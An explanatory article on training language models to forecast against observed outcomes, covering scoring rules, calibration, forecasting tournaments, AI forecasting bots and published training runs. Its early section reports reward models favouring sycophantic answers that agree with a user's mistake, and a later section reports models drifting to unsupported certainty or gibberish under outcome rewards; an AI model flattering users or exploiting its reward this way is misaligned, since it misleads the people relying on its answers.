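# Training question-answering AI on observed outcomes instead of human judgments

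## Two ways to grade an answer: what people think and what happens

Outcome-based training teaches an AI system to answer questions by scoring its answers against what later happened. For example, someone asks the system in March whether a bill will pass by 30 June, and it replies with a probability. In July, a person or a program looks up whether the bill passed, a formula scores the prediction against the result, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The systems are mostly large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The idea comes from forecasting tournaments, where people compete to predict public events, and prediction markets, where they bet on them.

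Developers usually grade answers by human preference instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then trains the question-answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer's reward therefore depends on what people think of it, or on what a model predicts they would think. This kind of training signal is a *judgment target*, while a signal that depends on what observers later saw happen is an *outcome target*. The AI system being trained on either target is the *answerer*.

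Grading answers by outcomes is attractive because it removes human beliefs from the reward. Those beliefs may still influence the reward, however, because people choose the questions, write the rules for settling them and often decide what happened.

### One question under both targets

Suppose the question is "Will this bill pass by 30 June?" and the rater who grades the answers puts the chance at 90%. The answerer replies with a probability *p*. A very simple judgment target would pay it according to how close it comes to the rater's view:

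reward = −(*p* − 0.9)²

A reply of 90% gets the highest possible reward, which is zero. The formula doesn't depend on what happens to the bill, so 90% would still get the highest reward even if a committee had shelved the bill in April. No real rater applies such a formula, but a rater who prefers answers that sound right to her rewards them in a similar way.

The outcome target puts *y* in place of the rater's number, where *y* is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it does not:

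reward = −(*p* − *y*)²

The formula no longer includes the rater's belief, so the reward is the same whether she is certain the bill will pass or has never heard of it.

One reason to grade by outcomes is that raters reward what looks right to them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Optimising harder, by picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they like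 the more supportive answer, or because they share the user's misconception, as the rater at 90% does.

The other reason is that raters cannot correct an answerer that knows more than they do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right, but its initial score was lower. When the graders checked with the specialists about several answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and in every one of these cases the corrected solution agreed with the model's. The marks weren't used for training, but if they had been, they would have pushed the model away from correct answers and towards the specialists' errors. The physicists could redo the calculation to check an answer, but a rater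 judging a forecast about a bill has to wait for the outcome.

### Scores that make honesty pay

An outcome target needs a formula that scores a probability against what happened. The obvious formula, which sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) applies it to a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she reports that sun is certain, her expected score rises to 0.7.

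A *proper scoring rule* removes that temptation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. *S*(*p*, *q*) is the score a forecaster expects if she reports *p* and believes *q*. The rule is proper if *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, so that no report has a higher expected score than her actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The definition assumes that the report does not affect the event.

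Two such rules dominate the work on AI forecasting. The *Brier score* is the squared difference (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. The outcome reward for the bill was just this score with a minus sign. A forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25, which makes that number a useful floor for skill. To see why the rule is proper, let *q* be the forecaster's real estimate that the bill passes. Her expected score is

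*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not contain *p*, so nothing she reports can change it. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. With a true belief of 70% the costs come out like this:

| Report | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
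| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Moving from an honest 70% to the rater's 90% raises the expected squared error by 0.04 under the outcome target and lowers it by exactly 0.04 under the judgment target. Both targets use squared error, but it is smallest at the rater's opinion under the judgment target and, in expectation, at the chance of the event under the outcome target. The expected error under the outcome target also includes the 0.21 that comes from the uncertainty of the bill itself, which later adds noise to training.

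The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. For the same 70% belief, an honest report has an expected log score of −0.61 and a report of 90% has −0.76. A report of 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because the bill might fail and the score would then be the logarithm of zero. The penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1 under Brier but unlimited under the log score. Training code usually limits the log penalty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) kept every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst valid forecast scored about −6.9.

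### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Forecasts are grouped by stated probability, often into ten groups. Each group has a gap between its average forecast and the share of its events that happened, and the error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a forecaster makes 60 forecasts at 70% and 40 at 20%, and 36 of the 60 events happen (60%) and 8 of the 40 (20%). The first group's gap is ten percentage points and the second's is zero, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

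Turtel and colleagues measured this error on 965 questions not used in training. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.110 before outcome training, 0.057 after training on the Brier score and 0.043 after training on the log score. Each trained result comes from a single run, so the improvement over the original model is stronger evidence than the ranking of the two trained models.

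A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. On those 965 questions, 28.5% of the events happened. A forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.204. The untrained model was badly calibrated but scored 0.186, and the Brier-trained version scored 0.165. Both beat the constant forecaster because they could tell more likely events from less likely ones, an ability that improves the Brier score but that calibration error doesn't measure.

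### What a question needs before anyone can score it

"Will this bill pass by 30 June?" is not yet a question with a score. It could mean passage by one chamber or signature into law, and it leaves open what happens if another bill absorbs this one. A full version might read:

> *Will the Clean Rivers Bill become law by 30 June 2027?* The question resolves Yes if the parliament's website shows that the head of state signed the bill between 1 March and 30 June 2027, local time in the capital. It also resolves Yes if parliament moves the bill's full text into another act and the head of state signs that act in the same period. Passage by one chamber does not count. If the website is unavailable, the official gazette is the source instead. Otherwise, the question resolves No. The forecasting site's administrators apply these rules.

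The first line is the question's wording. The *resolution criteria* follow, with a source, a fallback source and a deadline. The last sentence names the *resolver*, which is the person, voting body or program that applies the criteria and records the outcome. Settling the question is called *resolution*.

Most of this follows Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a website where volunteers forecast public events. Metaculus asks writers to define every term, plan for edge cases and leave resolution to the site's administrators. It rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. It also borrows a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments: a genuine clairvoyant who read the question should be able to say for certain whether the criteria came true. "Will Country X be at war with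 Country Y?" fails because states now seldom declare war and observers can argue about what counts. Questions about official statistics tend to do better. One from the training set of Turtel and colleagues asks whether US consumer prices would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report, giving a threshold, a source and a date in one sentence.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a second language model as the resolver. It read news from after the forecast date and never saw the forecast, so persuasive prose could not sway it. They contrast it with a judge model that grades an answer from the same material the answerer had. The resolver contributes evidence the answerer could not have had, rather than another opinion as such a judge does, even though an outsider might suspect that it reintroduces judgment.

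The resolver can still be wrong. Random mistakes only add noise to the score, but consistent ones are worse. If the resolver always counted a bill as law once one chamber had passed it, the answerer would learn to predict the resolver's reading of the rules, and the training target would again depend on a judgment.

Prediction markets let people bet on the same kind of question. The basic contract pays one dollar if the bill becomes law by the deadline and nothing if it does not. The contract is worth 70 cents to someone who believes the chance is 70%. If it sells for 60 cents, she expects to gain ten cents by buying, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 50% has reason to sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people read 63 cents as a 63% chance. That reading is approximate because the price is also affected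 by fees, the wait for the payout and the greater influence of richer traders. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that pooled forecasts of this sort are often surprisingly accurate. But a price before the deadline still reflects what traders believe, and only the payout depends on what actually happened.

### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so several attempts at one question give different chains of reasoning and different probabilities. For their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues drew eight answers to each question, scored each against the outcome and subtracted the average score of the eight. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average answers, including their reasoning, more probable and the below-average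 ones less probable. Suppose four answers about the bill give 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the bill passes. The 90% answer has the best Brier score, so training strengthens it most, even if the evidence supported 70%. If the bill fails, training weakens the 90% answer almost three times as much as a pass would have strengthened it. Over many bills that pass 70% of the time, training on balance strengthens the 70% answer most and weakens the 90% answer.

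That averaging takes many settled questions, which are scarce. For events that happen 70% of the time, the expected Brier scores of a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 60% differ by only 0.01. It takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. On any one question, the worse forecaster can get the better score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes the same problem with outcome rewards, because a lucky guess may turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong.

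Grading by outcomes is also slow. A rater can grade an answer within minutes, but the answer about the bill can't be graded until July, and an answer about sea levels in 2050 can't be graded for decades. Some outcomes are also disputed. For example, the bill may pass in a form that the criteria did not foresee, and somebody then has to rule on it. Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event, and a widely read forecast that the bill will fail may persuade its supporters to stop trying.

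## Forecasting tournaments as the model, from 2011 to 2026

Researchers scored people's forecasts against outcomes long before anyone trained a language model that way. In the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for the probabilities of political events up to five years away, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. His results, published in 2005, covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues recount in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015).

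The experts' reputations had not revealed this. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments*, a pundit's "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so almost no event contradicts it. A pundit whose prediction fails can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it will happen eventually. A probability with a deadline rules out both excuses. If there is no coup by December, an expert who gave it an 80% chance gets the same bad score however close the plotters came. But Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part, and he named no winners, so the study may show how experts forecast when they have no strong reason to do it well.

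### Questions that could be settled

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament. Five university-led groups recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for the same events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania, beat the others two years in a row. IARPA then stopped funding the other groups and supported the project until 2015, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

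IARPA chose the questions, so no group could favour topics that suited its own forecasters. Over the first two years 199 questions closed, 85 in the first and 114 in the second. Most named an event and a date. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office, by resignation, a lost vote or any other route, before 1 January 2012. Another was whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu during 2012, defined as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. About three-quarters were yes-or-no questions. Questions stayed open for between three and four months on average, ranging from 2 to 418 days, and forecasters could revise their answers until the close.

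The project used a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the usual figure, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers to every question would have given an average score of 0.53. The 743 people whom Mellers and colleagues followed through both years averaged 0.30. Tetlock's experts were often forecasting years ahead and IARPA's forecasters only months, which makes the two groups hard to compare, though the IARPA forecasters' record looks far better.

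Precise wording didn't remove every judgment from the results. A question that opened in September 2011 asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes happened in a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The project's trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15%, and untrained people working alone did slightly better at 1.31. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) defines "lethal" in its summary of the criteria as at least one civilian death, so someone presumably had to rule that a coast guard officer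 counted for the question to resolve as Yes.

### What made people more accurate

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. Some forecasters, chosen at random, took a 45-minute course in probability that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. Forecasters competed on leaderboards, but their pay did not depend on accuracy. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second.

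These are the average Brier scores from the second year, by when people made the forecast, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
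| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training did. Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04, but within teams it made a clear difference only in the middle period. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which could distort raw averages, so Mellers and colleagues ran their main tests on scores adjusted for each question's difficulty. The effects of teamwork and training appeared in both years and remained after the researchers accounted for how early and how often people forecast.

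A third group in the first year worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. Among forecasters with probability training, last-week scores (lower is better) averaged 0.29 for those who worked alone without seeing other forecasts, 0.23 for those who could see them, and 0.19 for teams. Other people's opinions were therefore useful evidence, even though they had no part in the score. A forecaster scored on outcomes can use what others believe, but benefits only when those beliefs turn out to be right.

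The last row of the table shows the largest differences. After the first year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, and put them in five elite teams as "superforecasters". They then revised their forecasts far more often than anyone else, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Revision mattered because early forecasts were often overconfident. Across the tournament, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

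But the project chose these people by their scores and did not randomly assign half of them to work alone. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of the elite teams from the ability their members already had. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created. Luck explains little of the group's lead, because its average accuracy did not fall in the second year, as it would have if the members had mostly been lucky. Some members did change each year, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

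Outcomes separated good forecasters from bad ones fairly quickly. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Reputation would have been a poor way to sort them, since the superforecasters included a plumber as well as a mathematics professor.

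The project's largest gain came from how it combined forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues attribute improvements of roughly 10% each to recruitment, training and collaboration, and a further 35% over a plain average to statistical methods. These methods gave better forecasters more weight and moved the combined probability away from 50%. The reason for the second step is that when several people reach 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. The winning forecasts were made entirely from human judgments, weighted using observed outcomes.

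### Questions the tournament left out

No question stayed open for much more than a year, because IARPA needed results while the contest was still running. Longer-term forecasts have remained hard to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Three years later it could score them on only 38 near-term questions, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on those questions, so the results don't show which group to trust about the later decades, which the tournament was created to study.

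The format also excluded questions that nobody could word precisely. IARPA could ask whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012, but it could not have settled whether American policy towards Syria was wise. Conditional questions partly addressed this limit. In one, forecasters gave the chance of another North Korean nuclear test if a United Nations committee extended its sanctions list, and the chance if it did not. Only one condition could come true, so half of every answer could not be checked, and neither could the effect of sanctions that the answer implied.

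Both limits apply to a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander bought for $8 in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes asking an AI forecasting service whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, a rival service gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it only compares judgments with each other, not with an outcome. The question might be hard to resolve even in 2040. The first service warned that the country has no routine count of colds, and that the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as a baseline.

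### AI systems enter the tournaments

Metaculus, the forecasting website, has run tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots, since 2024, now under the name FutureEval. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answers some of the same questions. Metaculus picks the ten bots on the opposing team by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. In the spring 2026 season, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the two teams shared 99 scored questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

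*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished the summer 2026 season 0.26 points per question ahead of the bots. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one team's probability divided by the other's. If the professionals gave such an event 70%, a deficit of 20.03 points would put the bots at about 57%, and a deficit of 0.26 would put them at 69.8%. The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to consider the teams equal, although a sample of this kind cannot rule out a modest lead for either side. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

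The best people may still have an edge over the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are well behind the leaders, and a combined forecast from all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result on ForecastBench, its ongoing test, which mixes questions that a program generates from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, the first AI system to do so. However, the institute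 last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. It acknowledges that this method grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' work, has an interest in disputing the result. It promptly did so in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. The project's own experiments support the point about teams. Yet FutureEval used current professionals who could talk to each other, and they finished level with the bots. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus, but that argument no longer holds after the spring and summer results.

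Its complaint about copying is harder to answer. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, and forecasts from an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked the forecasters with enough settled market questions in August and found that 442 had scored worse than the price they were given. After correction for the number of tests, none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Using the price is sensible because it is informative and the score rewards accuracy from any source. But two forecasters who both stay near the same price will get similar scores even if one of them would be much worse without it. On these questions, human judgments don't determine the reward but still influence the forecasts through the price, so equal scores are weak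 evidence of equal skill. FutureEval keeps its professionals' forecasts private, which prevents bots from copying them directly, though bots can still look up public markets.

These results put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. It is less certain whether they will pull clearly ahead. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and people are already close to that limit. Parity is consistent with that prediction, but also with steady improvement that is only now reaching the human level. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, expects further gains, partly because an AI system can do research in half an hour that would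 take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had doubted that such systems could compete.

### General models with research tools

These scores are not direct evidence that training on outcomes works, because most leading bots are general-purpose language models inside a program that guides them through research. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final number. In Metaculus' spring survey, the ten highest-ranked outside bot makers who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

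The research program adds a good deal to a bot's performance. Metaculus entered its own bots with one standard prompt and a choice of models, and the best of them came 18th out of 173 in the spring. An earlier Metaculus estimate, cited by Astral Codex Ten, was that such programs help about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Bot makers advise each other to backtest their designs on questions that have already resolved, so outcomes do influence these systems. But the makers use the results to choose prompts, models and tools, and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

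A few entrants have trained models themselves. Torchcast, whose systems led ForecastBench's early rankings in July, combines commercial models with some of its own, and the company Mantic has trained a model on whether events happened. A leaderboard rank doesn't show how much of a system's performance comes from such training rather than from a newer base model or a better news search. Measuring the effect of training requires testing the same model on the same questions, with the same evidence, before and after training.

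## Two models trained on whether events happened

Developers have made roughly that comparison in two published training runs. In both, they rewarded a language model's forecasts according to what had happened, then compared the trained model with the untrained version on questions not used in training. One run dates from 2025 and is partly the work of the researchers who later compared the Brier and log scores. The forecasting company Mantic published the other in March 2026.

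### 110,000 settled questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small for its time. About 10,000 of its practice questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on public events, and a program generated about 100,000 more from news. For each question, the researchers gave the model headlines published up to a chosen date before the outcome was known. The model reasoned in writing and then stated a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score. The reward did not use Polymarket's prices, so traders' opinions could influence the model only through their choice of what to bet on and any headlines that repeated those opinions.

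The model trained on the questions once, in chronological order. The order matters because a later outcome can reveal an earlier one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but it also means the model mostly practises predicting the near future, because it reaches each question having just learned from the events shortly before it.

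These are the Brier scores on 1,265 test questions, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, seven predictions combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

The trained system's squared error was 12% lower than the untrained model's, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to the market. Combining several predictions usually helps even without training, so the 0.190 reflects both steps. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, was a serious rival at the time. A simple bot that Metaculus built on it won the site's tournament for AI systems in the first quarter of 2025. But o1 is now several generations old, and beating it is weak evidence of how a model like this would compare with current ones.

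Turtel and colleagues also report much better calibration after training. In a May 2025 version of the paper, they reported a calibration error of 0.042 for the combined forecasts, significantly lower than o1's. In that version, they reported a Brier score of 0.193 and concluded only that the model matched o1 on accuracy. In the later version, they conclude that the model was significantly more accurate than o1.

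The researchers then simulated betting against Polymarket. The trained model made $52 on bets that cost $433, a return of about 12%, even though the table shows that the market's prices were much more accurate than the model's forecasts. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (confidence interval 8.0 to 15.7). The market's advantage in accuracy came from questions where traders were very confident, and on those the model did no better than chance when it bet against the traders.

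The profit is weaker evidence than the Brier scores. Every model in the simulation made money, including the untrained ones, even when they had to bet on every question. Polymarket may have been that easy to beat, or some headlines may have carried news that the recorded prices did not yet reflect. The May 2025 version had also reported the profit as $127, against $92 for o1.

During training, some models drifted towards certainty and gave probabilities near 0% or 100% that the evidence did not support. Others began to write gibberish, which a reward based only on the final number does not discourage. The researchers dealt with the gibberish by penalising nonsense, answers that were not in English and missing explanations. The drift towards certainty came from a step after the scoring.

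### How one outcome can teach a probability

Training can teach a model to predict a 70% chance that a bill will pass, even though each bill in the data either passed or failed. If 70% of similar bills passed, the updates from the passes and failures balance when the model predicts 70%.

Under the Brier reward, the push on a forecast *p* is the slope of −(*p* − *y*)², which is 2(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. At a forecast of 70%, the push is 0.6 upwards if the bill passes and 1.4 downwards if it fails. For bills that pass 70% of the time, the average push is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0, so the forecast stays at 70%. If the forecast for those bills is 90%, the average push is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.8 = −0.4, so the forecast falls.

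The model sees each bill only once, so this averaging has to happen across similar questions. Training on a failed bill in one country changes the parameters the model uses for a similar bill in another. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* relies on the same averaging to train AI agents to estimate whether they will complete a task, with each attempt's success or failure as the only label.

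The model could instead be trained to match a probability estimated in advance for each event. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, point out that this requires reliable estimates, which may not exist. For a one-off political event, the estimates would have to come from people or another model, so the model would again be trained on judgments.

### Dividing by the spread

Many developers train reasoning models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). Like the training in the comparison of scoring rules, GRPO takes a group of answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it breaks the guarantee of a proper scoring rule when outcomes are uncertain. This is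 much less of a problem in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

The smallest case has two answers. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model has given one forecast of 0.7 and one of 1.0:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 1.0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 1.0, after subtracting the group average | +0.045 | −0.255 | −0.045 |
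| 1.0, after also dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without division, the honest forecast scores 0.09 higher on average, as it should. With division, the forecast closer to the outcome gets plus 1 and the other gets minus 1, regardless of the size of their mistakes. The overconfident forecast is closer 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the honest one averages −0.4. For any event with a chance above 50%, the higher of the two forecasts is closer more often, so it always has the higher average score.

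Larger groups soften the effect but do not remove it. Bereket and Leskovec show that, in a large group, division weights each outcome by one over the spread of the rewards that the group would get if that outcome occurred. Suppose the model's forecasts for the 70% event all lie close to 70%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point then improves its Brier score by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it does not. The rewards are therefore 2.3 times as spread out when the event fails to happen, and division shrinks the penalty for failure by that factor relative to the reward for success. Training now behaves as if the event's chance were

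0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 2.33) ≈ 84%

Once the forecasts reach 84%, the rewards are 5.4 times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does, and the apparent chance rises to 93%. The forecasts keep moving towards 100%, or towards zero if the event's chance is below 50%. The log score gives the same ratios, so switching to it does not help.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simple experiment. They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. They then trained a tiny model to assign each category a probability between 1% and 99%, using the log score as the reward. With division, the trained model gave 1% for categories with a rate below 50% and 99% for those above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without division.

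They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on laboratory results to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in human cells. On genes it had not seen in training, its calibration error was 0.292 when the training method divided by the spread and 0.036 when it did not. Two other training methods that do not divide by the spread gave 0.038 and 0.040. Every version put 67% or 68% of its predictions on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

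The same thing happens with news events. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with and without division. Division made the forecasts too extreme, and both the Brier score and the log score got steadily worse during training, whichever was the reward. The model's top choice stayed about as accurate. Their analysis shows that division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another when a question has several possible answers.

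Turtel and colleagues had therefore removed the division from GRPO. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a reference score without dividing, and used it for their best system. Both versions made nearly the same simulated profit.

### Mantic's training run

Mantic also left out the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model later used in the comparison of scoring rules. A language model generated the roughly 10,000 training questions, which all asked whether some event would happen before a given date.

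The system separates research from prediction. Before training, research agents looked up each question and stored a summary. For "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", they might collect reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean and statements by the president. The model being trained read the summary and described several scenarios, each with a weight and a range of dates on which the event might occur. A program combined these into the chance that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score. Mantic had also tried the log score but found training less stable, possibly because its penalties have no limit.

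The test used questions from Metaculus' tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *baseline score* is a rescaled log score. Answering 50% on every question scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8. A forecaster would score 38.6 by always giving the correct answer a probability of 65%, and 45.8 by always giving it 69%. A forecaster who gave every event 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous quarter, would have scored 22.3.

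Before training, Mantic's model was well behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the test. After training, it was marginally ahead. Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts from different models. That combination used two forecasts from its trained model, giving it a 40% weight, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The trained model's weight was this high partly because it made different mistakes from the others. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 tended to agree, so adding one to the other helped little. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, followed by the trained model.

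Without the research summaries and the tools for describing scenarios, training added only 3 points instead of 7. The model trained without them never reached 38.6, the score of the untrained model that had both. The summaries and tools together therefore helped more than outcome training, but Mantic removed both at once, so it is unclear whether the summaries or the tools mattered more.

Ye and colleagues separated these influences more carefully. Their model ran its own searches during training, so it could also learn from outcomes what to search for. It forecast each event at several dates, which turned 1,028 outcomes into 3,965 scored forecasts. Training lowered its error on later events from 0.731 to 0.626, measured as a Brier score summed over all possible answers, as in IARPA's tournament. They then had several models forecast from the articles that the trained and untrained versions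 had found. The trained version's articles lowered the error by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one's error was about 0.06 lower. The model had therefore improved mostly at turning evidence into a probability, and much less at finding evidence. The market's forecasts were still better than the trained model's.

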